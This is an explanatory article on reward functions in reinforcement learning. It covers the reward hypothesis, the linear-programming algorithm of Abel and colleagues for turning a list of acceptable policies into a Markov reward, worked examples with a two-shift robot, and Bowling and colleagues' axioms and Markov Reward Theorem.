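# Constructing a reward function for any specified goal: the algorithms and their limits

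## What does it mean for a reward to represent a goal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A reward is a number that the agent receives after each step. The designer, who sets up the training, usually starts with a goal that isn't expressed in numbers, such as delivering a parcel without breaking it. Constructing a reward function means finding a rule that assigns numbers to steps so that an agent maximising them does what the designer wanted. Researchers have found algorithms that do this from a formal statement of the goal, and have proved that for some goals no such rule exists.

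### Environments, policies and value

An environment consists of states, the actions available to the agent, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. It does not include a reward. One example is a grid whose cells are the states, where the agent can move up, down, left or right. One cell holds a goal and another a fire, and the run ends when the agent enters either. If the floor is slippery, a move to the right may carry the agent up instead.

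A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each situation. It is deterministic if the same situation always leads to the same action. Following a policy produces a history, also called a trajectory, which is a finite sequence of observations and actions. A transition is one observation together with one action.

A Markov reward depends only on the latest transition. A reward for entering the goal cell is therefore Markov. If the reward also requires an earlier visit to some other cell, it is Markov only if the agent's observation records that visit. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, concentrate on Markov rewards partly because they are standard in the field and partly because rewards over whole histories are hard to learn, because the number of possible histories grows very quickly with their length.

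Later rewards usually count for less. The discount, written γ, is a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward once for every step that precedes it. The value of a policy π is the discounted sum of reward that it earns on average from the start:

V(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and E is the average over all chance outcomes. Suppose that γ is 0.9, that every ordinary move gives a reward of −0.1, and that entering the goal gives a reward of 1. An agent that reaches the goal on its third move gets a discounted total of −0.1 + 0.9 × (−0.1) + 0.81 × 1 = 0.62. If the third move instead has a one in five chance of ending in the fire, with a reward of −1, the total in that case is −0.1 − 0.09 − 0.81 = −1.00. The value of the policy is then 0.8 × 0.62 + 0.2 × (−1.00), or about 0.30.

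The discount can vary from one transition to the next, as it does in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). The third reward is then multiplied by the discounts on the first two transitions. If every discount is 1, the rewards are simply added up. A discount of 0 on some transition cuts off all later rewards, as the end of a game does.

### The reward hypothesis

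In 2004 Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, stated the reward hypothesis. It holds that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward, received over time, is a good way to understand every goal and purpose.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". Bowling and colleagues point out that if both this definition and the hypothesis are right, solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI. More immediately, if the hypothesis holds, a designer can give a reward-maximising agent any goal, and a reward that fails to capture the goal is just the wrong choice of numbers. If the hypothesis fails for some goals, a designer could adjust the numbers indefinitely without finding a set that works.

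Researchers disagree about whether the reward hypothesis holds. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions, and *The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that whole classes of natural tasks refute it. Bowling and colleagues ask what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to be true of it, without trying to affirm or refute the hypothesis itself. Their question seems more productive, because Sutton's statement of the hypothesis doesn't specify what counts as a goal or what it takes for a reward to capture one.

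### Two questions about a task

Abel and colleagues use a thought experiment with a designer, Alice, and a learning agent, Bob. Alice first thinks of a task she would like Bob to learn, which raises the task question of what a task is. She then creates a reward function, and perhaps chooses a discount, to convey the task to him. This raises the expression question of which learning signal can convey any task to Bob. Abel and colleagues treat reward as an answer to the expression question only.

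Without this separation, the reward hypothesis would be hard to test. If a task simply is a reward function, as much of the field's practice assumes, then reward can express every task by definition. But Alice may think of the task quite differently. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, a blog post by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021) that shares its title with their paper, gives as examples a sentence ("balance this pole") and an imagined state of affairs, such as any winning position on a chess board.

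Alice may also understand the whole environment, while Bob has to learn about it by acting in it. Bowling and colleagues allow for this by defining the designer's preferences over the designer's own observations, which can include things the agent never sees.

Whether a reward can represent a task depends on how the task is specified. A task stated in English might be hard to translate into a reward merely because ordinary language and numbers work at different levels of abstraction. To prove anything, researchers need to state the goal formally, and they have mainly done so in four ways.

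### Four ways to state a goal

The coarsest kind of goal is a set of acceptable policies. Alice lists the deterministic policies that count as good, and all others count as bad. A reward represents this goal when every good policy has a higher value, from the starting state, than every bad one. Abel and colleagues usually also require all the good policies to have the same value. Some goals have a reward that meets the first requirement but none that meets both.

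A partial order on policies lets Alice make finer distinctions. She may rank some policies as excellent, others as passable and others as intolerable, and leave the rest uncompared. A reward represents the order when a policy she ranked above another has a higher value, and policies she declared tied have equal values. Because values are numbers, they also rank the pairs she left uncompared, but the reward can rank those pairs either way and still represent the order.

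Alice can also rank histories of some fixed length, though this requires a longer specification. Such rankings suit goals that depend on how the agent succeeds as well as whether it does, such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal within twenty. A reward represents such a ranking when the discounted sums of reward along the histories agree with her comparisons.

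The fourth form, which Bowling and colleagues use, is a preference relation over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over finite histories. When chance plays a part, a policy determines only the probability of each history, so choosing a policy means choosing a lottery. For any two lotteries, the preference relation specifies which is at least as good. Bowling and colleagues use this relation to rank policies. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery over histories of length n is at least as good for every n from some point onwards. A reward and a discount represent the goal when comparing policies by value, again for every n from some point onwards, gives exactly this ranking, so the reward may not introduce a preference that the designer lacks.

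Bowling and colleagues move away from policies because a goal that already specifies the behaviour leaves the agent little to work out beyond carrying it out, which fits poorly with the idea that intelligence lies in finding out how to achieve goals. A preference over histories concerns what should happen and leaves the means to the agent. It also doesn't refer to a particular environment, because the environment only limits which lotteries are available. A list of policies is still a natural starting point for a designer who knows a small environment well and can recognise good behaviour in it. Each approach has its own algorithm, one starting from acceptable policies and the other from preferences between lotteries. Abel and colleagues treat the discount as part of the environment, while Bowling and colleagues derive it from the preferences.

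### Why the best policy is not enough

A much simpler standard is that the reward makes the designer's desired policy optimal, but this is too easy to meet. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, observe that for any deterministic policy whose choice depends only on the current state, some Markov reward makes it optimal. One such reward is −1 for every step that departs from the policy and 0 for every other step.

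A task can identify the best policy without determining how the other policies compare. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, which has a goal and a fire like the grid above. The task "reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour, but it does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that stays at the start for ever. Suppose that the agent never slips, that the goal and the fire are each three moves from the start, and that moves and the goal carry the same rewards as before. The table gives the values of three policies for different fire rewards.

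| Reward for entering the fire | Reach the goal on the third move | Wander for ever | Enter the fire on the third move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −1.00 | −0.19 |
| −1 | 0.62 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| −5 | 0.62 | −1.00 | −4.24 |

Reaching the goal is best in every row, so an agent that learns perfectly will behave the same way under all three rewards. But if an agent never finds the goal, its behavior will depend on which reward it was given. With no penalty for the fire, burning scores higher than wandering because it stops the negative reward for moving. With a penalty of 1, the two are tied. Only the largest penalty ranks wandering above burning, as most designers would want.

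This matters because training often stops short of the optimum. Skalse and Abate note that finding the best possible policy is typically not feasible in fields such as robotics, and conclude that a reward must correctly order the imperfect policies that training might produce. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) use the same standard to compare 17 ways to specify objectives, and say that a ranking of policies is the most fine-grained standard they know of. A ranking contains strictly more information than a set of acceptable policies, because the set only divides the policies into two groups, without ordering those within each group. Using rankings also keeps the subject close to decision theory, which studies which preference orderings a utility function can represent.

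Reproducing a complete ranking of policies is a demanding standard, however. Russell and Norvig's grid has four columns and three rows. Apart from the wall, the fire and the goal, it has nine cells, and the agent can choose among four moves in each. That gives 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic policies and more than 34 billion pairs of them, and no designer has a view on every pair. A proof that no reward reproduces some complete ranking may therefore depend on comparisons that the designer would happily drop. Such a proof also does not show that reward cannot single out the best policy.

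### Reward as notation

On all of these definitions, the numbers matter only through the comparisons they produce. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, generalize this view using the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. Two sentences can differ in form and still describe the same event. They argue that rewards belong to the syntax of goals. A reward of 7 has no meaning until the rewards are combined, over time and over random outcomes, into values that rank policies, and the meaning is the preference that this ranking expresses.

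Doubling every reward in the fire example doubles every value in the table but changes none of the comparisons, so on this view the doubled reward represents the same goal. Abel and Ho base this on a classic result in decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that when a utility function captures a preference of the kind their theory covers, its numbers are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit.

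Reward shaping, in which a designer adds rewards for intermediate progress, can be a less obvious change of notation. Abel and Ho describe a runner who aims to finish the Boston marathon in under four hours and, to stay motivated, also tries to beat the previous day's time. If the added reward is only for improvement, the best plan is to improve, slip back and improve again without end. Penalising backsliding as well fixes this. Formally, the designer gives each state s a score Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over an unending run, the discounted additions cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. Every policy from that start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so their ranking stays the same.

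Reward also guides learning, as in shaping, where it gives the agent hints that help it find good behaviour sooner. Results about representing goals concern only reward's other role, which is to specify the goal.

The choice of notation still has practical effects. Abel and Ho list eleven "goal languages", including Markov reward, average reward and temporal logic, and rate eight of them as more expressive than Markov reward. Markov reward is easier to compute with, because an algorithm can work out the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Abel and Ho speculate that any account of goals that relates to experience will come down to some kind of preference relation. They also cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who denies that every pair of experiences can be compared. If Chang is right, some goals do not supply the complete ranking of lotteries that a reward is supposed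 to reproduce.

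## Can a reward be computed from a list of acceptable behaviours?

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that takes a list of acceptable policies and either returns a Markov reward that represents it or reports that none exists. The algorithm also needs a full description of the environment, including the transition probabilities and the discount. Any reward it returns is a table with one number for each state-action pair.

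### From a list to a linear program

The method works because the value of a policy depends on the rewards in a very simple way. Take one policy and count how often the agent takes each action in each state, weighting every visit by the discount. The expected discounted number of visits to state s with action a is

ρ(s, a) = P₀(s, a) + γP₁(s, a) + γ²P₂(s, a) + …

where Pₜ(s, a) is the probability that, after t steps, the agent is in state s and takes action a. To get the value of the policy, multiply each ρ(s, a) by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results. The visits don't depend on the rewards, so the algorithm can compute them first and treat the rewards as unknowns. A requirement that one policy be worth more than another then becomes a linear inequality in those unknowns. Linear programming is a standard method for finding numbers that satisfy many linear equations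 and inequalities while making some quantity as large as possible.

The algorithm has six steps:

1. It collects what Abel and colleagues call the fringe, which consists of every policy that is not on the list but differs from some listed policy in exactly one state.
2. It computes the expected discounted visits of each listed policy and each fringe policy.
3. For each listed policy, it writes an equation that gives the policy the same value as the first one on the list.
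4. For each fringe policy, it writes an inequality: the policy's value plus a margin ε may not exceed the value of the first listed policy.
5. It runs a linear program to find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.
6. If the largest ε is above zero, it returns those rewards. Otherwise it reports that no reward represents the list.

The margin rules out a reward of zero everywhere, a useless solution that would satisfy all the inequalities if they only required fringe policies to be worth no more than listed ones. The published pseudocode doesn't limit the rewards, but a working version must, because doubling every reward doubles the margin, so there would be no largest margin. Restricting rewards to the range from −1 to 1 fixes this without changing whether a suitable reward exists, since any reward that works still works when scaled down to fit.

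### A robot with two shifts

Suppose a robot alternates between morning and evening shifts, whatever it does, and starts in the morning. On each shift it can clean or inspect. The discount factor is 0.5 per shift. Mornings come at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so their discounted count is 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 4/3. The discounted count of evenings is 1/2 + 1/8 + … = 2/3.

The rewards for cleaning and inspecting are m₁ and m₂ in the morning, and e₁ and e₂ in the evening. The robot has four deterministic policies.

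| Policy | Morning | Evening | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₁₁ | clean | clean | V₁₁ = 4/3 m₁ + 2/3 e₁ |
| π₁₂ | clean | inspect | V₁₂ = 4/3 m₁ + 2/3 e₂ |
| π₂₁ | inspect | clean | V₂₁ = 4/3 m₂ + 2/3 e₁ |
| π₂₂ | inspect | inspect | V₂₂ = 4/3 m₂ + 2/3 e₂ |

If Alice, the designer, accepts only π₁₁, the fringe consists of π₁₂ and π₂₁. The two inequalities are V₁₂ + ε ≤ V₁₁ and V₂₁ + ε ≤ V₁₁. Substituting the values from the table turns them into

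ε ≤ 2/3 (e₁ − e₂) and ε ≤ 4/3 (m₁ − m₂)

With rewards between −1 and 1, neither difference can exceed 2, so the first inequality limits the margin to 4/3 and the second limits it to 8/3. The largest possible margin is therefore 4/3, which is achieved by a reward of 1 for cleaning and −1 for inspecting on both shifts. The values are then 2 for π₁₁, 2/3 for π₁₂, −2/3 for π₂₁ and −2 for π₂₂.

### Why the fringe is enough

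The algorithm never compared π₂₂ with the listed policy, yet π₂₂ ranked below it. Abel and colleagues prove that this always happens. Their proof uses the policy improvement theorem, a standard result in reinforcement learning. The theorem implies that changing the action in one state at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering the value from the start.

Suppose the linear program has found rewards that give every listed policy a higher value than every fringe policy. Take a listed policy and improve it step by step until it is optimal. Every policy along this path is on the list, because the first one outside it would belong to the fringe and so have a lower value than the policy before it. The optimal policy is therefore on the list. Now take any unlisted policy and improve it step by step until it reaches that optimal policy. The last policy before this path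 enters the list belongs to the fringe, and its value is at least as high as the starting policy's. Every listed policy has a higher value than this fringe policy, and therefore a higher value than the starting policy.

The shortcut doesn't miss any solutions either. It uses only some of the full definition's constraints, so any reward that satisfies the full definition also satisfies these. Therefore, if the linear program has no solution, no reward satisfies the full definition.

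Restricting the check to the fringe greatly reduces the work. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 deterministic policies, but a single listed policy has only 30 neighbours, because each neighbour changes its action in one of the ten states to one of the three alternatives. In general, with k listed policies, n states and m actions, the fringe has at most kn(m − 1) members. The bound in the published proof omits the number of states, but correcting it does not change the conclusion that the fringe stays manageable.

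The proof also implies that if a reward represents a list, it must be possible to get from any listed policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, without leaving the list. Few lists drawn at random have this property. For example, with four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and 3,240 possible two-policy lists. In only 324 of these lists do the two policies differ in exactly one state, so a reward can represent at most one in ten of them.

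### A different job on each shift

Suppose now that Alice wants the robot to do both jobs every day and doesn't mind which comes first. Her list contains π₁₂ and π₂₁. The fringe contains the other two policies, under which the robot does the same job twice. From the table,

V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁

because both sides contain each of the four rewards once, with the same weights. The algorithm requires V₁₂ and V₂₁ to be equal and requires V₁₁ + ε and V₂₂ + ε to be no greater than V₁₂. Adding the two inequalities gives V₁₁ + V₂₂ + 2ε ≤ V₁₂ + V₂₁. Since the sums are equal, ε cannot be above zero, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

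Whether the robot should clean in the evening depends on what it did in the morning, but a Markov reward for evening cleaning can't take that into account. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to a violation of temporal indifference, an axiom they add to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

Abel and colleagues give a more natural example in their blog post, where the task is to go all the way around a grid either clockwise or counterclockwise. The right move in each cell depends on which way the agent has been going, which can't be determined from its position alone. Their paper has a similar example, in which the agent may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one. A goal that allows several coherent ways of behaving but forbids mixtures of them is likely to fail like this.

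Skalse and Abate point out that Abel and colleagues prove their negative results by counterexample and do not give necessary and sufficient conditions for a reward to exist. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) gives such a condition for lists of policies. It treats the expected discounted visits of each policy as the coordinates of a point. A reward that ranks every good policy above every bad one exists exactly when the convex hull of the good points (the smallest convex region containing them) does not meet the convex hull of the bad points.

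If we plot the robot's four policies by the discounted number of mornings and the discounted number of evenings spent cleaning, they form the corners of a rectangle. The two policies that Alice accepts are at opposite corners, as are the two she rejects, so the lines joining each pair cross in the middle. This point gives the robot's expected visits if it tosses a coin at the start to choose between the two policies she accepts, and also if it tosses a coin to choose between the two she rejects. Every Markov reward therefore gives both gambles the same expected return.

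Alice can't make this list representable by choosing the discount herself. Abel and colleagues prove that no combination of a reward and a discount represents it, nor does any combination of a reward and a set of transition probabilities. This follows from the requirement that listed policies connect through single changes. The two good policies differ on both shifts, and each policy in between is bad, whatever the discount and wherever the actions lead. Choosing the discount does make some other goals representable, so the result shows only that it doesn't work for every goal. Comparing policies from every state, and not just from the start, doesn't make this list representable either.

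### Equal values or just higher ones

The algorithm as described gives all the good policies the same value, which Abel and colleagues call equal realisation. Under their looser standard, range realisation, each good policy only needs a higher value than every bad one.

Suppose Alice accepts anything except inspecting on both shifts, so her list is π₁₁, π₁₂ and π₂₁. A reward of 1 for cleaning and 0 for inspecting gives these policies values of 2, 4/3 and 2/3, and gives π₂₂ a value of 0. Each acceptable policy has a higher value than π₂₂, so the list has a range realisation. But it has no equal realisation, because if V₁₁, V₁₂ and V₂₁ were equal, the equation V₁₁ + V₂₂ = V₁₂ + V₂₁ would mean that V₂₂ equalled them too.

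To test for range realisation, the linear program omits the equations and compares every fringe policy with every listed policy. This requires more inequalities but is otherwise the same computation. Allowing a range of values doesn't help with the goal of doing a different job on each shift. The values of the two good policies have the same sum as those of the two bad policies, so the good values can't both exceed both bad ones.

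The choice between the two standards depends on what Alice means by her list. Under the range realisation above, an agent that learns perfectly will always clean on both shifts, because that policy has the highest value. This is fine if Alice only wants to avoid bad behaviour, but if she wants the agent to be indifferent among the acceptable policies, the reward has introduced a preference she doesn't hold.

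Equal realisation is much more restrictive. In an environment where every policy visits every state, the optimal policies are exactly those that choose an optimal action in each state. A list therefore has an equal realisation only if it amounts to a menu of allowed actions for each state, with every combination permitted. For example, Alice could allow either job in the morning and only cleaning in the evening. The reward that Skalse and Abate use for a single policy then works if it is changed to give 0 for every allowed action and −1 for every other. Her list of three policies isn't a menu, because any menu that includes all three allows both jobs on both shifts and so also includes π₂₂.

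Menus are also much shorter than lists. If Alice rules out one of four actions in each of ten states, she has described 3¹⁰ = 59,049 acceptable policies with ten prohibitions. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (2022) focuses on goals of this form. The designer starts with an existing reward and looks for the smallest change that leads the agent to adopt an admissible policy, which is one that takes an allowed action in every state it actually visits. Its choices in other states don't matter.

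### Policies that differ only in an unreachable state

That exemption for unvisited states avoids another kind of failure. Suppose both actions in the morning lead to another morning, so evening never comes. Alice lists only π₂₁, which inspects in the morning and would clean in the evening. The policy π₂₂ also inspects in the morning, but would inspect in the evening. The two policies therefore have identical visits, and every reward gives them the same value. Without the exemption, π₂₂ would be in the fringe, so the largest margin would be zero and the algorithm would report failure.

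Bowling and colleagues reply that Alice's preference concerns something that never happens. They argue that she cannot prefer one policy to the other, because both produce the same distribution over histories. Miura excludes such lists by definition, calling a list consistent only if no good policy has the same expected visits as a bad one.

This reply seems right, so the example is weak evidence against the reward hypothesis. The goal of doing a different job on each shift is a more serious counterexample, because an observer could tell from the robot's behaviour whether it had achieved that goal.

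In practice, unreachable states can still mislead anyone using the algorithm. In Russell and Norvig's grid, if the agent never slips, the quickest route to the goal takes five moves and passes through five of the nine available cells. A policy that follows this route can assign any of four actions to each of the other four cells, so 4⁴ = 256 policies produce identical behaviour. If Alice lists only one of them, the algorithm will report that no reward exists, even though the behaviour she wants is easy to reward.

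### Rankings of policies and histories

Abel and colleagues use the same technique when Alice supplies a partial order on policies. The algorithm computes the visits of every policy she mentions, then turns each strict preference into an inequality with a margin and each tie into an equation. It does not use the fringe, because these constraints already encode everything Alice asked for.

A ranking with only two comparisons can rule out every Markov reward. Suppose Alice prefers π₁₁ to π₁₂ and π₂₂ to π₂₁, because she wants the robot to finish the day with the job it started with. From the table, V₁₁ − V₁₂ and V₂₁ − V₂₂ both equal 2/3 (e₁ − e₂). Her first preference requires this quantity to be positive and her second requires it to be negative, so no Markov reward can satisfy both.

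A ranking of histories is even simpler, because the algorithm doesn't have to average over chance. The discounted reward of each history is a weighted sum of the unknowns. For example, a morning of cleaning followed by an evening of inspecting earns m₁ + 0.5e₂. Each comparison between two histories again gives one linear constraint. No reward function can express the goal of doing a different job on each shift as a ranking of histories either, because the two histories with different jobs earn a total of m₁ + m₂ + 0.5(e₁ + e₂), and so do the two histories in which the robot repeats a job.

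### How much computation it takes

All three versions run in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. Computer scientists usually consider this efficient. But the input includes Alice's list or ranking, which can grow exponentially with the number of states. To rank every policy in a world with 10 states and 4 actions, she has to place 1,048,576 of them, and adding one more state would multiply that number by four. Abel and colleagues estimate that the linear program takes time proportional to the cube of the number of constraints, which would be around 10¹⁸ operations for the 10-state world.

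The guarantee also depends on allowing rewards to take any numerical value. Some designers might prefer a small set of values, such as 1 for approval and 0 for everything else. Abel and colleagues prove that deciding whether any such reward satisfies a given set of comparisons between policies is NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and finding one would prove that P = NP.

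The proof shows how comparisons between policies can encode a version of 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be made true or false so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause involves three variables. In the corresponding environment, the agent makes a single choice, which sends it at random to one of several final states, each with a reward of 0 or 1.

Each variable has two final states, "true" and "false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. Alice ranks this action strictly between one that certainly earns 0 and one that certainly earns 1. Its average reward must then be one half, so exactly one of the two states has a reward of 1, and that state determines whether the variable is true or false. A clause requiring at least one of three variables to be true becomes an action that leads to each of their "true" states with equal probability, and Alice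 ranks it above the action that earns 0. A procedure that could always find the rewards quickly could therefore solve the puzzle quickly.

This encoding fails when rewards are unrestricted, because both states for a variable could have a reward of one half. That solution would satisfy the linear program, but it wouldn't determine whether the variable is true or false. Rounding such rewards to 0 or 1 might reverse some of Alice's comparisons.

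### How often lists fail

Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random lists in small random environments to find out whether failures are common or confined to contrived cases. The standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and random transition probabilities, and the standard list had two policies. They varied one feature at a time, drew 200 lists for each setting and tested each list for both equal and range realisation.

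Abel and colleagues varied the number of states from two to six and the number of good policies from one to five. They also varied the number of actions, the discount and the unpredictability of the transitions. In nearly every setting, rewards could not represent every list, and the share they could represent fell as the lists grew longer. In many cases the algorithm could make the good policies better than all the others but couldn't make them equally good.

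The share of lists that had a reward fell most strikingly when they made the good policies less alike. They started from one random policy and produced the others by tossing a weighted coin in each state to decide whether to replace its action with a random one. As they weighted the coin more towards replacement, fewer lists had a reward. This fits the proof about the fringe, since policies that differ in many states are unlikely to connect through single changes.

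These experiments show that inexpressible lists are easy to find, but not what share of real goals would fail, because designers don't choose policies at random. The policies that satisfy "never enter the fire" are closely related, while those that satisfy "go round in either direction" are very different from one another. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they used.

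### Learning from a computed reward

Another experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward that the algorithm had produced. It used Russell and Norvig's four-by-three grid, where the agent had a 0.35 probability of slipping and moving at right angles to its chosen direction. The list contained two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent in a cell next to the fire chose a direction that could not lead into it and made progress only by slipping.

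The agent used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and updates its estimates after every step. Abel and colleagues averaged the results over 50 runs, each with 250 episodes of ten steps. They compared the computed reward with the usual one, which gives 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. After each episode, they measured how closely the agent's current policy matched the nearer of the two listed policies, counting only states that the agent's policy would reach.

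The agent quickly learned one of the listed policies when trained with the computed reward. With the usual reward, it learned more slowly and settled slightly below a perfect match with the list. This confirms that an ordinary learning algorithm can use the computed reward, but it doesn't show that the computed reward is better in general. The experiment measured agreement with the list used to build that reward, and the usual reward favours somewhat different behaviour. Abel and colleagues also attribute the faster learning to the amount of knowledge in the list.

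### Why not just hand over a policy?

Someone who can list all the good policies hardly needs a reward, since Alice could pick one of them and program the agent to follow it. She also has to know the transition probabilities before she can run the algorithm, whereas much of the appeal of reinforcement learning is that an agent can find good behaviour in an environment nobody has fully described. These practical problems add to Bowling and colleagues' complaint that goals stated as behaviour leave the agent little to work out.

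In Abel and colleagues' thought experiment, Bob, the agent, can't directly follow a policy written in terms of Alice's states if he perceives less of the environment than she does. She can still send him a reward after each step and let him learn what he can. However, she has to write the list of acceptable behaviours, and the reward she computes from it may not work if the environment changes.

The algorithm therefore has limited use for programming agents, but it is more useful as a diagnostic test. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2022) suggest using it to identify cases where the state description may be insufficient for learning the task. When the algorithm finds no reward for doing a different job on each shift, Alice learns that adjusting the reward values won't help as long as the robot's evening state contains no record of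 what it did that morning.

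## Which preferences have a Markov reward?

Linear programming can test one goal in one environment at a time. Bowling and colleagues give a general condition. They prove that a preference relation over lotteries has a Markov reward and a discount exactly when it satisfies five axioms. Four come from von Neumann and Morgenstern. The fifth, temporal indifference, limits how a step can affect preferences between the futures that might follow it.

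### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Suppose Alice's robot delivers parcels, and each parcel arrives on time, late or broken. She prefers on time to late, and late to broken.

Completeness requires Alice to either prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them. This rules out goals that involve values with no common measure. Bowling and colleagues cite Ruth Chang's example of justice and mercy.

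Transitivity means that if Alice prefers one lottery to a second, and the second to a third, she also prefers the first to the third. For example, if she prefers an on-time parcel to a late one, and a late one to a broken one, she must prefer an on-time parcel to a broken one. Cyclical preferences, in which every option is worse than some other option, violate this axiom.

The independence axiom concerns gambles that share an outcome. Suppose Alice can choose between two gambles on a coin toss. On tails, the robot breaks the parcel in both. On heads, it delivers the parcel on time in the first gamble and late in the second. Since Alice prefers on time to late, the axiom requires her to choose the first, however the coin is weighted. A goal that values certainty for its own sake can violate the axiom, because the shared outcome then affects the choice.

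Alice ranks a late delivery between an on-time parcel and a broken one, so continuity requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between a guaranteed late delivery and a gamble with probability p of an on-time parcel and 1 − p of a broken one. If she wouldn't accept even a tiny risk of breakage to get the parcel on time, no such p exists.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when some utility function u represents them. The function assigns a number to each history, and Alice prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. Suppose she sets the utility of an on-time parcel to 1 and a broken one to 0. If her break-even probability is 0.7, a late parcel has utility 0.7.

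### A reward that depends on the whole history

These four axioms already guarantee a reward if it may depend on everything that has happened so far. Let h·t be the history h followed by the transition t. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for t as the change in utility that it brings:

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h)

Without discounting, the rewards along a history add up to its utility minus that of the empty history, because the intermediate terms cancel. The empty history's utility is constant, so ranking lotteries by total reward gives the same order as Alice's preferences.

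This reward can even express the goal for which linear programming could not find a reward, in which the robot does a different job on each shift. Suppose a day with two different jobs has a utility of 1, and every other history of up to two shifts has a utility of 0. Inspecting in the evening then earns a reward of 1 if the robot cleaned that morning, and 0 if it inspected.

The drawback is that whoever calculates the reward may need a complete memory of the past. A robot that chooses between two jobs on each of 30 shifts has 2³⁰ possible histories, which is more than a billion. Alice can't assign a utility to each one separately, and a robot that treats each one as a different situation will rarely encounter the same one twice. Bowling and colleagues therefore look for an additional axiom that makes it possible to calculate the reward from the latest transition alone. *History-Dependent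 Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead begins with axioms for preferences that depend on the full history, then reduces that history to a smaller state.

### Expressing how strongly Alice prefers something

A preference relation only ranks lotteries, but comparisons between gambles can also reveal how strong a preference is. Suppose Alice prefers A to B α times as strongly as she prefers C to D. In terms of utility,

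u(A) − u(B) = α[u(C) − u(D)]

Moving the negative terms to the other side gives

u(A) + αu(D) = u(B) + αu(C)

If we divide both sides of the equation by 1 + α, the weights on each side add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities. The equation now means that Alice is indifferent between two gambles. One gives A with probability 1/(1 + α) and D otherwise, and the other gives B with probability 1/(1 + α) and C otherwise. She can express this indifference without mentioning utility.

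Temporal indifference applies this idea to a preference before and after a step. Let t·A be the lottery that puts the transition t in front of whatever history A produces. The axiom requires every transition t to have a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, such that Alice prefers t·A to t·B exactly γ(t) times as strongly as she prefers A to B. For all lotteries A and B, she must therefore be indifferent between these two gambles:

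- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and B otherwise
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and A otherwise

Suppose t is a wait at a red light, A is delivering an intact parcel, and B is delivering a broken one. If γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fifty-fifty, and Alice doesn't mind which delivery follows the wait. She may dislike the wait, but both gambles include it with the same probability.

If γ(t) is 1/2, waiting halves the strength of her preference for an intact parcel. She is then indifferent when the probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3. In a fifty-fifty gamble, she would rather have the broken parcel arrive after the wait. If γ(t) is 0, she doesn't care about anything that happens after t, as when a game has ended.

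The axiom rules out goals for which a past step reverses the order of two futures. If the robot should do a different job on each shift, inspecting in the evening is better than cleaning if it cleaned in the morning, but worse if it inspected. No factors between 0 and 1 can produce both preferences. The axiom also rules out steps that make Alice care more about what follows, such as getting a board-game card that doubles all points scored from then on.

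### The Markov Reward Theorem

Bowling and colleagues' main result is that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function u, a reward r and a discount γ for which

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every transition t and history h. The empty history, written ∅ here, has a utility of 0, and the expected value of u ranks lotteries as Alice does. Applying the equation repeatedly to a history of three transitions gives

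u(t₁·t₂·t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃)

This is the usual discounted sum of rewards, except that each transition has its own discount.

To get from the axioms to a reward, choose the utility function that gives the empty history a utility of 0. This is always possible, because von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves the zero point free. Define r(t) as u(t), the utility of the history that contains only t. Then apply temporal indifference with A as the history h and B as the empty history. The two gambles must have the same expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ(t) gives

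u(t·h) + γ(t)u(∅) = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The second term is 0 and u(t) is r(t), so this is the equation in the theorem.

In the other direction, suppose the equation holds. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees the four classical axioms, which leaves only temporal indifference to prove. Averaging the equation over the histories in a lottery A gives

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t)u(A)

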